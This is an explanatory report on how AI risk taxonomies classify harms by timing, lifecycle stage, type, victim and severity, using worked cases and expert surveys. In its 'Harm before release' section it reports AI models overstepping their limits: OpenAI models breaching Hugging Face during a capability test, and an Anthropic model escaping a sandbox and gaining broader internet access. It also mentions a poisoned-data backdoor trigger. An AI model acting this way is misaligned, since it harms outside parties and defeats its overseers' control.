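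Aggarwal, Basotia and colleagues (2026) date risks by their cause in *ASTRA*, a framework for AI risks in India. They argue that by the time a harm appears in a working product, the conditions for it were probably in place at the design stage. They apply this even to malicious deepfakes made by a user, because the developer failed to build in safeguards. They count something as a safety risk if a new version of the AI could conceivably reduce it. This approach suits developers, who need to know what they can still fix, but a police officer investigating the voice fraud would be more interested in when the phone call took place.

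| Case | When the cause enters | When the harm occurs | When somebody notices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring bias | When the firm gathers or labels the data | At every unfair ranking | When somebody compares groups |
| Voice fraud | When the criminal chooses a victim | During the call | When parent and child next speak |
| Chatbot dependence | In training, if the company rewards long conversations | Over months of use | When family or a doctor sees the change |
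| Trading crash | When the firms' agents begin to interact | Within minutes | Almost at once |
| Test escape | When the developer trains the model and plans the test | During the test | Perhaps days later |
| Job loss | When firms adopt the software | Over several years | When employment figures come out, if then |
| Poisoned data | When the developer collects the file | When the thief uses the trigger | When somebody links the thefts to the model |
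| Water use | When the owner chooses the site | During training and use | In the first dry summer |

Five of the eight cases have causes that begin before deployment, but the test escape is the only one whose harm falls entirely before it. Slattery and colleagues suggest that organisations concerned about safety during development may find the 13% of risks labelled "before deployment" especially relevant. A team that read only those entries could miss chatbot dependence, which it can prevent, because most descriptions of that risk focus on what happens to users.

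### Who can act at each stage

A finer classification sorts risks by the stage of the system's life at which they arise. Aggarwal and colleagues list design, training, deployment, adaptation and decommissioning. These can be divided further into eight stages, whose main advantage is that each one helps identify the people who can still change something.

| Stage | Example of a risk that can enter | Who can act |
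|---|---|---|
| Planning | The owner chooses a site with little water | The owner and the planning authority |
| Data | The developer collects the planted file | The team that gathers and checks data |
| Training | The company rewards long conversations | The engineers who set the objective |
| Evaluation | The developer tests a capable model behind weak barriers | The people who design and monitor the test |
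| Release | A service lets anyone clone any voice | The company's managers and, for some products, a regulator |
| Operation | Trading agents from several firms interact | The firms using them and the market regulator |
| Update | A new version loses an old safeguard | The developer and the businesses that retest it |
| Retirement | The company withdraws a companion that people depend on | The company and anyone who holds a copy |

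Repairs usually become harder as a system moves through the stages. Before training, a developer can delete the planted file. After release, it has to produce a clean model and persuade forty firms to install it. But not every case belongs at the earliest stage where someone could have prevented it. Otherwise almost any harm would count as a planning failure, because the company could have decided not to build the system.

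### Seven sources of harm

Suresh and Guttag (2021), in *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm throughout the Machine Learning Life Cycle*, divide the process from data collection to deployment much more finely and identify seven sources of harm. They want to replace the phrase "biased data" because it presents a dataset as a fixed object and leaves out the choices that produced it.

Three kinds of bias concern data. Historical bias arises even if people measure and sample the world perfectly, because the world itself is unfair. Word embeddings, which represent words as lists of numbers learned from text, link "nurse" with women because the text does. Representation bias arises when a dataset contains too little about some of the people or things the model will be used on. About 45% of the 1.2 million images in ImageNet came from the United States and only 1% from China. A classifier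 trained on them did worse at recognising bridegrooms in pictures from countries such as Pakistan. Measurement bias arises when the recorded quantity is a poor substitute for the one that matters. Software that predicts whether defendants will reoffend often uses arrests as a measure of crime, but police watch minority communities more closely and so make more arrests there.

Two kinds of bias arise in building the model. Aggregation bias comes from using one model for groups that differ. For example, general language tools misread posts by young people involved with gangs in Chicago, in which words that seemed aggressive could be lyrics by a local rapper. Learning bias comes from modelling choices that widen gaps in performance. Engineers often shrink a model to make it cheaper to run, and the smaller model tends to keep what it learned about common features and lose what it learned about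 rare ones.

Evaluation bias arises when the test data doesn't resemble the people the system will serve. Dark-skinned women appeared in only 7.4% of the images in one common face-analysis benchmark and 4.4% in another. A program that failed on all of their images could still score 95.6% on the second benchmark. Deployment bias arises when people use a model for something other than its intended purpose, such as when courts use a prediction of reoffending to help decide how long a sentence should be.

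Suresh and Guttag also write the process as a chain of functions. A sampling function *s* picks the people in the dataset from the target population. Functions *r* and *t* turn the qualities of interest into recorded features and labels. Training produces the model *f*, *k* scores it on test data, and *h* turns its output into a decision, often with a person's help. Each repair works on only part of this chain. Hiring bias, for example, can come from too few records for one group, which is a fault in *s*, or from biased ratings by managers, which is a fault in *t*. A single "data" stage would cover both faults, but collecting more records would not fix the second, because the new records would pass through the same *t*.

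The seven sources can overlap. For example, software that predicts reoffending illustrates both measurement bias and deployment bias. The framework is also much better suited to harms from models that classify or predict than to other harms from AI. Voice fraud and water use don't fit naturally under any of the seven sources, and the framework doesn't cover what happens when a company withdraws a model.

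### Harm before release

An AI system can harm outsiders even while only its developer is using it, as the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 showed. OpenAI (2026) announced that its models had been taking an internal test of their hacking ability and had apparently gone looking for the answers. For the test, the company had turned off some of the safeguards that its public products have, to measure what the models could do without them.

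Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) had come out five days earlier, before the company knew whose models were responsible. It reported that the intruder had accessed some internal datasets and several credentials, and that there was no evidence of tampering with the public models and datasets it hosts. *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach ‘warning shot’ over autonomous AI agents* (Avcioglu, 2026) gives the dates from OpenAI's later technical report. OpenAI's models were active in Hugging Face's systems from 11 to 13 July and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on 19 July and informed Hugging Face the next day. Hugging Face, the victim, had therefore noticed the harm at least three days before OpenAI, the developer.

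Under Slattery and colleagues' reading of deployment, the incident happened before deployment, because only OpenAI was using the models for the test. But Metz reported in *AI models breached Hugging Face's system during capability test* that the models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable one that OpenAI had not released. GPT-5.6 Sol was already a product, so a coder who looked at the model instead of its use could choose "after deployment". The other model was a research prototype that OpenAI said it had never intended to release, so "before deployment" is an odd description of its actions. Another coder might reasonably choose "other" for the whole event.

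The eight-stage axis classifies the incident more clearly, under evaluation. That label points to the people who designed and monitored the test, who would also carry out most of the remedies OpenAI promised: more isolated test environments, stricter network restrictions and better monitoring. Suresh and Guttag's evaluation bias would be the wrong code despite the similar name, because it covers tests that give misleading scores, and this test did damage while it was running.

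A taxonomy without a timing axis avoids the problem. Homeland Security Newswire's *How Should AI Be Regulated?*, which mentions the incident, proposes starting from the interests that AI can threaten: privacy, autonomy, equality and safety. It counts security harms under safety, so the break-in would go there whether or not OpenAI had released the models. This is a sensible way to decide whether Hugging Face deserves protection, but a regulator using it would not see that rules applying only to products on the market might come too late.

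Metz also describes an internal test at Anthropic in which a researcher urged an early version of its Mythos model to escape from an isolated computer and send a message. The model succeeded, then went further and gained broad access to the internet. A timing axis meant for today's models should therefore separate internal use from release to customers. It should probably also separate testing from ordinary internal work, because a company that lets an unreleased model write its software has deployed it in most practical senses.

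### Systems that keep changing

Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that their timing categories simplify the way companies now work. Developers release a model, monitor it, retrain it and release it again. Suppose a company updates its chatbot every month, a change in training makes the June version more flattering, and users are harmed in July. The training change came before the June version's release but long after the chatbot's first release, so the timing label depends on whether the coder is dating the version or the product. Recording the version number along with the dates would remove the ambiguity.

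A model can also become harmful without anyone changing it. Suresh and Guttag point out that data representing Boston thirty years ago will probably not represent the city today. If a bank kept using a model trained on that data, the fault would develop gradually as the city changed, and the bank could limit the harm by checking the model against recent customers.

A model's decisions may also affect the data used to train its successor. In one of Suresh and Guttag's examples, a company counts errors at several factories and watches one of them more closely. It finds more errors there, which appears to justify watching that factory even more closely. If the company trains a model on these counts, the model's recommendations will affect the next set of counts. After a few rounds, the same fault is in the data, the model and its use, so assigning the risk to one stage would be arbitrary. Harm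 that builds up slowly, as in the chatbot dependence case, is similarly hard to date because no single conversation marks its beginning.

### Retirement

A company may have to withdraw the same model several times, on dates that depend on who is using it and how. OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024. According to The Hans India's *Users mourn the loss of their ‘romantic’ companion as OpenAI retires GPT-4o model*, the company withdrew it from ChatGPT in August 2025, restored it for paying users after they protested, and removed it from the app again on 13 February 2026. Software developers could still use some versions. *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet 量子位, gave 23 October 2026 as the date on which the earliest of these versions would end.

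The withdrawals affected people who had grown attached to the model or relied on it. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) examined 1,482 posts from the protests and found that 402, or 27%, expressed attachment to the model, for example as a companion. Other users had spent a long time learning its quirks and building their work around its answers, and felt that the change had wasted this effort. These posts can't show how common either problem was among all users. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI retires ChatGPT-4o, leaving loyal users grappling with loss* reported OpenAI's figure that about 0.1% of customers used the model daily, which is at least 100,000 people. Some relied on it as an accessibility aid, including a woman with ADHD whom it helped with daily routines.

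Keeping GPT-4o available also carried risks. Several US lawsuits alleged that it had contributed to harm, and some researchers questioned whether its agreeable answers reinforced unhealthy thinking. Etienne Brisson, founder of the support group The Human Line Project, expected some users to grieve but hoped that removing the model would reduce harm. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher who regards users' attachment to a model as a safety concern in itself, because it can lead them to oppose the model's withdrawal. This happened in August 2025, when protests helped to keep GPT-4o available to paying users for about six more months.

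Labelling all this "after deployment" would group the harm of using a companion with the harm of losing it, although the remedies differ. Warnings and limits on use may prevent dependence, while people who are already dependent may need notice, a period when both models are available, and a way to keep their conversations. These measures won't satisfy everyone. Blake (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6* that users were again objecting in November 2026 and that some called the replacement inferior.

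Copies of a model can stay in use after its developer retires it. In October 2026, according to 量子位, one GPT-4o supporter proposed that OpenAI publish the model's weights as an archive, without the training data or internal tools. Users could then keep the model without OpenAI having to run it. But OpenAI could not correct or recall the published copies, even if a court found that the model had harmed people. In the poisoned data case, suppose the developer withdraws the model but six of the forty firms keep running their own copies. The trigger still works at those six firms, and the developer may no longer be watching for thefts.

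A model can still pose risks when nobody is using it. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the research prototype involved in the July break-in and restricted researchers' access to it. Deleting the prototype would have removed the risk of theft but might have destroyed evidence while outside organisations were preparing to assess what the models had done. The same problem arises with conversations stored by a companion chatbot. A user's family may need them for a lawsuit, but if the company keeps them, someone could steal the user's private messages years after the chatbot has closed.

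## What the harm is and who suffers it

If a thief publishes the messages that a companion chatbot has stored, the user loses privacy. So does a sister whose illness the user mentioned, even if she has never used a chatbot. If such thefts become common enough to discourage people from seeking help online, they also harm people whose messages were not stolen.

A taxonomy can classify the type of harm separately from who suffers it, such as a person, a group or a whole society. Many taxonomies combine the two in one list, with "psychological harm" beside "societal harm". If an app makes half of a country's teenagers anxious, two coders who agree on all the facts may then choose different categories, one "psychological" because of the type of harm and the other "societal" because of the number of victims.

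### Five classes of harm

Many of the usual names for types of harm come from research on bias. Shelby, Rismani and colleagues (2022), in *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems*, reviewed 172 papers and frameworks, mostly from computing, and grouped the harms they found into five classes.

| Class | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Representational | A system portrays a social group unjustly or ignores it | An image search for "unprofessional hairstyles" returns a disproportionate number of pictures of Black women |
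| Allocative | A system withholds opportunities or resources from a group | Advertisers use race to choose who sees adverts for homes |
| Quality of service | A system works less well for some groups | Speech recognition makes 35 errors per 100 words for Black speakers and 19 for white speakers |
| Interpersonal | A system damages relations between people, or a person's health, privacy or sense of control | An abuser locks a partner out of devices connected to the internet |
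| Social system | A system damages a society's institutions, knowledge, economy or environment | Bots spread propaganda that makes a view look more popular than it is |

One class of harm can lead to another. Software that transcribes video interviews may mistranscribe applicants with a certain accent, which is a quality-of-service harm. If some of them are rejected because of the errors, that is an allocative harm. Developers could find the transcription errors with an accuracy test before any employer bought the software, but the rejections would appear only in hiring records.

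The social-system class differs from the others because it mainly describes who suffers. Bias in one firm's hiring is an allocative harm. If the same bias spreads through the economy and entrenches inequality, it is also a social-system harm, though each rejected applicant loses the same thing as before. The classes also fit ordinary crime poorly, because most of them describe how systems treat marginalised groups, the main concern of the research under review. A thief who empties bank accounts may choose victims without regard to their group.

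### Harms an outsider can check

CSET's scheme, one of those used by the AI Incident Database, divides harms by how easily an outsider can verify them. *Adding Structure to AI Harm* (Hoffmann and Frase, 2023) defines tangible harm as material harm that a third party can observe, such as an injury, a financial loss or damage to property. Nobody can directly observe intangible harm, such as bias, a loss of privacy or psychological damage. If a child watches a violent video on YouTube, a parent can see the video and the child's tears but not the psychological harm, which could occur without tears.

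Intangible harms are harder to count than tangible ones. When CSET's annotators worked through about 100 incidents, they identified deaths most consistently and disagreed more often about intangible harm. In one incident, a Scottish football club's automatic camera kept mistaking a referee's bald head for the ball and missed the match. Some people would call this an inconvenience, while others might say it distressed the fans or the referee. CSET stopped trying to separate intangible harms in the database that had happened from those that only could happen, partly because news reports seldom contain enough detail.

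Intangible harms can be more serious than tangible ones, and many incidents involve both. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, families suffered tangible harm from debts and intangible harm from discrimination, because the model treated a second nationality as a sign of fraud. Counting only tangible harms would give a fairly reliable total but leave out the discrimination.

MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* now uses 13 categories of harm, ten of them based on CSET's. The other three are psychological harm, epistemic harm (damage to people's knowledge or beliefs) and child sexual exploitation and abuse. CSET had left psychological harm out of the version it made for the database, which made cases like chatbot dependence hard to record.

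### Types that change with the number of victims

*A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms* (Abercrombie, Benbouzid and colleagues, 2024) presents a list of harms intended to help members of the public recognise and report them. More than 25 volunteers built the list from existing taxonomies and a collection of over 1,500 incidents and issues. They tested drafts by making more than 1,000 annotations of 39 incidents.

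Abercrombie and colleagues' taxonomy divides harm into nine types and 69 specific harms. Six types mainly describe the damage itself, which can be loss of autonomy, physical harm, psychological harm, reputational harm, financial or business harm, or violations of human rights and civil liberties. The other three, "societal and cultural", "political and economic" and "environmental", mainly describe what is damaged. The list is broader than most. Of the nine schemes they compare, including their own, only four cover autonomy and only four cover the environment.

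The list includes illness twice, as "personal health deterioration", which is a physical harm, and as "damage to public health", which is a societal and cultural one. Abercrombie and colleagues intend these to be distinct, but acknowledge that damage to public health becomes likely when many people's health gets worse. If a medical chatbot's bad advice made 30 people ill, an annotator would probably record a physical harm, and would add a societal one if it made 30,000 ill. Annotators may list several harms for each incident, so both records would be correct. But a chart of harm types over several years could show societal harm rising simply because the chatbot had gained users.

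With two axes, the type would be "illness" in both cases, and only the level would change.

### What ethical theories add

Every list of harms depends on a view of what is bad and for whom. *In Quest of an Extensible Multi-Level Harm Taxonomy for Adversarial AI* (Khan and Prithula, 2026) names 66 harms in eleven categories. To make the list acceptable to people with different views, it also rates how eleven ethical theories regard each category. The theories include utilitarianism, which judges acts by their effect on total well-being, and John Rawls's theory of justice, which gives priority to the worst off.

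The averages in the paper imply that a category of harm gets three points if a theory condemns it directly, two if indirectly, one if conditionally and none if the theory is neutral. Physical or medical harm has the highest average, at 2.91, and digital and technological harm the lowest, at 1.64. The low score may reflect a poorly chosen category, since "digital" describes how a harm comes about and the entries under it range from surveillance to electronic waste.

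Khan and Prithula report strong consensus on nine of the eleven categories, but their evidence is weaker than this suggests. Their significance test compares each category's average score with zero, the score for neutrality. No theory scored zero on any category, so the test was almost certain to give a significant result. They count "social or relational harm" as a strong consensus even though five of the eleven theories condemn it only conditionally.

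Their list of victims is more useful. It has seven classes: individuals, groups, institutions, non-human life, natural systems, built systems, and abstract things such as democratic norms. The theories give these classes different weight, which helps explain why people who agree on the facts of a case may disagree about its importance. In the hiring bias case, a utilitarian would add up the rejected applicants' losses. A follower of Rawls would care more if the applicants belonged to an already disadvantaged group, and someone who starts from individual rights might object strongly to a single unfair rejection.

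### Individual, collective and societal harm

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) distinguishes harm to people, organisations and ecosystems in its AI Risk Management Framework. People may be harmed as individuals, as groups or as a society. "Ecosystems" include connected systems such as global finance and supply chains as well as the natural environment, so the trading crash and water use cases could both count as harm to ecosystems.

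In *Beyond the individual*, Smuha (2021) focuses on harm to people and distinguishes harms by whose interest is wrongfully set back. Suppose the police use a face recognition system that often misidentifies people of colour. If they wrongly stop someone because of it, that person suffers an individual harm. The harms to all the people of colour whom the system misidentifies add up to a collective harm, even if these people are strangers to one another. Societal harm is a setback to an interest that everyone shares, including people who have never been scanned. In this case, it is the interest in living in a society that treats its citizens equally.

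Adding up the harms to individuals would not reveal the harm to society. Suppose a political campaign uses personal data to send misleading messages to voters, persuading 20,000 of them to switch to its candidate, who wins by 15,000 votes. Each of the 20,000 might report only a small loss, or none if they still like the candidate. The total would be tiny, yet the country would have a government it would otherwise have rejected. Consent makes the total even more misleading, because people who agreed to share their data may have nothing to complain about while a company uses it to influence others who never agreed.

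Some societal harms also depend on how common a practice is. If one benefits office relies on software whose reasoning nobody can follow, claimants can appeal and the courts can probably cope. If every office relies on it, officials may no longer be able to justify their decisions to anyone. Multiplying the harm done by one office by the number of offices would therefore underestimate the total.

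A society consists of people, so a societal harm may be the sum of the harms to all its members, including those not yet born. Even so, the usual way of counting includes only the people the system dealt with. In the election example, it would leave out every voter who received no message.

### Five thousand rejections

A small bias can do a great deal of harm even when it is impossible to prove in any one case. Suppose a screening tool wrongly rejects 5% of the 500,000 applicants from one group, but only 4% of other applicants. Because of that difference, the tool wrongly rejects 5,000 more people in the group than it would at the 4% rate.

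The tool wrongly rejects 25,000 members of the group. It would have wrongly rejected 20,000 of them even at the error rate for everyone else, so the higher rate accounts for the other 5,000. None of those 5,000 can show from their own file that the higher rate caused their rejection. A woman from the group who proves that her rejection was a mistake has shown only a one in five chance that the higher rate caused it. Her file looks much like that of a man outside the group whom the tool also wrongly rejected.

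Comparing the two groups' total wrongful rejections reveals the bias. The totals differ by 5,000, while chance would typically produce a gap of about 200 if the tool treated both groups alike. Reviewers would have to determine which rejections were mistakes, but a sample would be enough. If they checked 10,000 random applications from each group, they should find about 500 wrongful rejections in one and 400 in the other, while chance would typically produce a gap of about 30. A single employer with 1,000 applicants from each group would expect about 50 and 40, and a gap of that size often arises by chance. The company that sells the tool, or a regulator with data from many employers, could therefore detect the bias when a single employer could not.

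*The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025) notes a similar pattern among people who check a machine's decisions. The reviewers in the British English test scandal probably trusted the voice recognition software too much. Such bias is hard to see in one decision but becomes clear across many.

The screening tool does harm at all three levels. Each wrongly rejected person loses a chance of a job, the group loses 5,000 more chances than it would at the others' error rate, and hiring becomes less fair, which affects everybody. Smuha gives two reasons why individual lawsuits seldom deal with such cases. In the "knowledge gap problem", people do not know about the harm or cannot prove what caused it. In the "threshold problem", each person's loss is too small to justify the cost of a challenge. The legal article *Regulating Algorithmic Harms* argues that small, invisible harms like these accumulate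 unregulated, and that weak accountability and opaque algorithms make the problem worse.

Smuha suggests borrowing remedies from EU environmental law, which doesn't rely only on people who can prove that pollution harmed them. A public authority that wanted to use AI in its decisions would publish an assessment of the likely effects and invite comments. An agency would monitor the effects of AI, as the European Environment Agency does for the environment. Members of the public could challenge a decision that broke the rules, even if they couldn't show that it had harmed them personally. For the screening tool, monitoring would probably help most, because an agency could combine figures from many employers. The rule of law would be harder to monitor because it is so abstract, though Smuha points to existing indexes that break it into parts.

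Lawmakers have tended to focus on harm to individuals. According to openparliament.ca, a witness told Canadian politicians that AIDA, the country's proposed AI law, focused on individual harms and would have companies check whether their products could cause them, an approach the EU had also taken. The witness objected that this did not address autonomous systems such as those already trading on financial markets.

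### Affected parties who are easy to miss

A developer that studies its customers can overlook people who never chose to use its product. Women shown in fake sexual images, for example, usually have no account with the app that made the images, and Hoffmann reports that this harm overwhelmingly affects women and girls. Abercrombie and colleagues, by contrast, define harm as damage to "third-parties" that results from using a system. Read literally, this would exclude a chatbot's own users, though their category of psychological harm seems intended to include them. A taxonomy can avoid both omissions by recording whether the affected party used the system.

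Future people are harder to include because nobody can interview them. When firms automate entry-level work, some of those who lose most may still be at school, as may some of those who lose most when a town runs short of water in twenty years. Khan and Prithula's list of victims covers the living and the dead, whose reputations may suffer, but it has no entry for people not yet born.

Taxonomies differ in how they classify environmental harm. Abercrombie and colleagues treat it as a type of harm, Shelby and colleagues place it within social-system harm, and Hoffmann and Frase include the natural environment among the entities that can suffer harm. In the water use case, it is clearer to record the loss (water) separately from those who lose it, such as households, farmers and fish. An official who recorded only the households might approve a plan that supplied them by draining a wetland.

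AI systems might also be affected parties. Under Smuha's definition, that depends on whether they have interests that someone can set back. Khan and Prithula's list could include them either as software, among built systems, or as "artificial" lifeforms, among living things. If AI systems have interests, deleting the research prototype from the July break-in might harm the prototype itself. A taxonomy can't settle whether they have interests, but its makers can include a category for AI systems and leave it empty for now.

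### The eight cases

| Case | Type of harm | Tangible? | Who bears it | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring bias | Lost opportunity and unequal treatment | Partly | Rejected applicants, and everyone with an interest in fair hiring | Individual, collective and societal |
| Voice fraud | Financial loss and misuse of identity | Partly | The parent, and the person whose voice the criminal cloned | Individual |
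| Chatbot dependence | Psychological harm | No | The user and the user's family | Individual, or collective if there are many such users |
| Trading crash | Financial loss | Yes | Investors and people with pensions | Collective and societal |
| Test escape | Loss of confidential data and the cost of repairs | Partly | The outside company, and perhaps its customers | Organisation |
| Job loss | Loss of income and training | Yes | Workers, and school-leavers who would have taken the jobs | Collective and societal |
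| Poisoned data | Financial loss | Yes | Customers and the firms that used the model | Individual, collective and organisation |
| Water use | Loss of water and damage to habitats | Yes | Residents, wildlife and future residents | Collective, societal and environment |

The test escape shows why NIST's level for organisations is useful. Under Smuha's levels, a coder would have to treat the outside company as an individual or ignore it.

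Incident records tend to omit other broad harms besides job loss. Hoffmann's study of incidents excludes the effects of AI's energy use and the ways AI companions affect people's relationships, because these rarely appear as separate events. Ranking levels of harm by counting incidents would therefore underestimate harm to society.

Voice fraud, the trading crash and poisoned data all involve financial loss. A bank might compensate the victims of all three in the same way, but it would need a different plan to prevent each kind of loss.

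### Starting from the harm

Some lawyers want regulators to start from harms instead of particular technologies. A legal scholar writing in Homeland Security Newswire observes that US rules have mostly developed one technology at a time. The Take It Down Act of 2025, for example, covers intimate images shared without the subject's consent, including deepfakes. A harm-centred law would instead set duties for any system, company or person that threatens a protected interest, such as privacy.

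The main argument for this approach is that people's interests stay the same when technology changes. A person has the same interest in controlling intimate images of themselves whether someone makes a fake with photo-editing software, an image generator or whatever replaces it. A law that defined the offence by the type of model would need amending each time the technology changed. Abercrombie and colleagues chose to classify harms instead of causes for much the same reason. Starting from interests also places duties on companies that might otherwise argue that a rule was written for a different product. In January 2026, Google and Character.ai, which makes a role-playing chatbot, agreed to settle a lawsuit from a mother whose 14-year-old son had used the chatbot heavily and died by suicide. Her complaint of harm would have been as serious if he had used another kind of program.

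Job loss, water use and the trading crash don't fit easily under privacy, autonomy, equality or safety, the four interests that the legal scholar lists. *Regulating Algorithmic Harms* builds its typology from the same four. The scholar says that the list is not exhaustive, but a regulator who used it unchanged would protect individuals better than societies.

A more serious objection is that knowing the type of harm isn't enough to know what to fix. Hoffmann studied more than 200 incidents and found six mechanisms behind them: systems designed to do harm, misuse, attacks on AI systems, AI failures, failures of human oversight, and "integration harm", in which a working system causes harm because of where people use it. Better security can reduce misuse and attacks but not integration harm, and better testing can reduce AI failures without improving oversight.

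Two of Hoffmann's examples involve the same type of harm and similar victims. In Arkansas, a program that set the hours of home care for disabled people mishandled diabetes and cerebral palsy, and miscalculated the hours for more than 19% of recipients. The remedy was to correct the program. NarxCare, a program that doctors and pharmacists use, scores patients' risk of misusing opioids. Doctors don't have to follow the score, but many fear losing their licence if they appear to prescribe too much, so some patients in severe pain struggle to get medicine. A more accurate score would help some of these patients, but it wouldn't remove the doctors' fear.

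A law could still protect both groups of patients by requiring a way to challenge the decision, without specifying what had gone wrong. Hoffmann recommends complaint procedures in which a person reviews the AI-supported decision. In Arkansas, neither the agency nor the vendor found the errors until a lawsuit forced them to inspect the program, and such a review might have exposed the errors sooner. It would probably help NarxCare patients less, because the reviewing doctor could fear the same investigation.

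## Grading risks by severity, scale and reversibility

Suppose a regulator receives complaints about both the Arkansas home-care program and NarxCare but can investigate only one this year. Both programs harmed sick people who needed help, so the type of harm doesn't show which case is more urgent. The regulator needs to know how severe the harm from each program is, how many people it affects, and whether it can be reversed.

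Most of the axes discussed so far sort risks into groups with no order, such as "human" and "AI". Severity, scale and reversibility rank risks without measuring the gaps between ranks. "Severe" harm is worse than "minor" harm, but it could be twice as bad or a thousand times as bad. Statisticians call such scales ordinal, and people often make mistakes when they do arithmetic with them.

### Seven ways for a risk to be worse

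People who call a risk "severe" may be answering any of seven questions.

| Axis | Question | Lower | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity per person | How badly does it hurt each victim? | An applicant misses one interview | A chatbot user dies |
| Scale | How many people does it hurt? | One parent loses money to a voice fraud | A crash shrinks a million pensions |
| Breadth | How many places or sectors does it reach? | One valley runs short of water | Firms in many countries stop hiring school-leavers |
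| Duration | How long does it last? | Share prices fall for an hour | A worker's pay stays low for decades |
| Reversibility | Can anyone restore what was lost? | A bank refunds stolen money | Nobody can recall leaked medical records |
| Speed | How fast does the harm grow? | Jobs disappear over several years | Prices collapse in minutes |
| Probability | How likely is it in a stated period? | One chance in 10,000 this year | Certain this year |

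Harms of the same scale can differ in breadth. If 500 people in one town need intensive care on the same day, the local hospital can't treat them all, but fifty cities could easily treat ten each. A harm can also be temporary but irreversible. An applicant who spends a year out of work can't get that year back, even after finding a job.

Lists of criteria for grading risks are common in the literature. Chin cites one that includes severity, geographic scale, reversibility, recurrence and timeframe. Khan and Prithula treat reversibility and duration as attributes that make any type of harm more or less serious.

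European rules use several of these axes. The Safety and Security chapter of the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) gives providers of the most advanced models a voluntary way to meet their duties under the AI Act, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu. Chin reports that the chapter identifies systemic risks by characteristics including high velocity, compounding or cascading effects, harm that is difficult or impossible to reverse, and asymmetric impact, where a few people or events can set off a very large harm. The law firm Gilbert + Tobin notes that speed matters because a fast risk may outpace mitigations. If an exchange needs ten minutes to halt trading, a five-minute crash is worse than a fifty-minute one, but the difference matters much less if the exchange can halt trading in one minute.

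Every signatory must assess the risks of cyber offence, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Gilbert + Tobin point out that this list leaves out fundamental rights. Signatories must also look for other risks with the listed characteristics, but hiring bias would probably match those characteristics poorly because it builds up slowly and a firm can correct its model, even though it could affect millions of applicants.

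Irreversibility can shorten legal deadlines as well, as in the AI Act's two-day limit for reporting disruptions of critical infrastructure. Signatories must also report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days, according to another law firm, BCLP. Providers have longer to report a death, even though death is irreversible, probably because a quick warning can protect other power stations but can't help someone who has already died. The deadlines are therefore a poor guide to how serious lawmakers think each harm is.

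### Asking 272 experts

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked experts to grade the 24 subdomains that Slattery and colleagues had drawn up. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see the others' answers and reasons, and then revise their own. The 272 experts came from 37 countries, and 214 completed all three rounds, which ran from September to November 2025. Experts graded only the risks they said they knew about, so the number grading each risk ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency.

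For each risk, each expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of severity, from negligible to catastrophic, for the five years to 2030. They did this twice, first assuming that companies and governments carry on as they are, then assuming that they make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts". A catastrophe meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or a comparable intangible loss, such as the global collapse of democracy.

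The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if current trends continue. These are the five risks with the highest average severity.

| Risk | Average severity (1–5) | Chance of catastrophe, current trends | Chance with mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
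| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 5–10% |

The experts expected mitigations to make every risk less severe. Even so, they gave all 24 risks more than a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, and five more than 10%: the three in the table, environmental harm (12%), and inequality and unemployment (11%). Their estimate fell by about ten percentage points for competitive dynamics and seven for power centralisation, which might mean that races between companies are easier to restrain than monopolies. But high estimates also have more room to fall, and Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their design can't separate the two explanations. They also didn't define "pragmatic" precisely, so each expert may have imagined a different set of policies.

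The experts also rated, from 1 to 5, how vulnerable different groups are to each risk and how responsible they are for dealing with it. Users and "affected stakeholders", such as employees subject to an AI system's decisions, had median vulnerability ratings of 4 or 5 for nearly every risk. Affected stakeholders' responsibility ratings were 2 or 3. Developers of general-purpose AI mostly received 4 or 5 for responsibility, as did governments, regulators and standards bodies. Companies that supply computing power and data received 2 for vulnerability to most risks.

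Aviation has a similar split, since passengers die in crashes that manufacturers and regulators are supposed to prevent. Saeri and colleagues argue that aviation addresses this with compulsory standards and liability, which are new or missing for AI. Their evidence on responsibility is harder to use than their evidence on vulnerability, because a single rating combined who ought to act, who is able to, and who contributes to the harm. More data would not settle the disagreement between two of the experts. One thought that users should answer for discriminatory uses, because a knife maker who had to answer for every stabbing would sell only blunt knives. The other compared developers to social media platforms, which are a better point of intervention than the individuals who share falsehoods.

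### What the estimates can support

The study does not support a strict ranking. The average severities of the top five risks differ by only 0.05, and the 95% interval for a catastrophe from dangerous capabilities (16.9–26.4%) overlaps with the interval for false information (8.9–18.1%).

In GlobeNewswire's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026), the press release for the study, the researchers advise against combining the probabilities because the risks overlap. For example, an AI system that helps terrorists make a biological weapon belongs under both dangerous capabilities and weapons, so the two estimates partly describe the same event. Competitive dynamics overlaps with almost all the other risks because it is a source of them. If 18 risks were independent and each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe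 would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85%, but that calculation doesn't hold for overlapping risks.

News readers may also misunderstand what counts as a catastrophe. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) reported a one-in-five chance of AI gaining dangerous weapons capabilities or causing harm that "could kill millions". But an expert who expected $100 billion in losses and no deaths would have given the same answer as one who expected millions to die.

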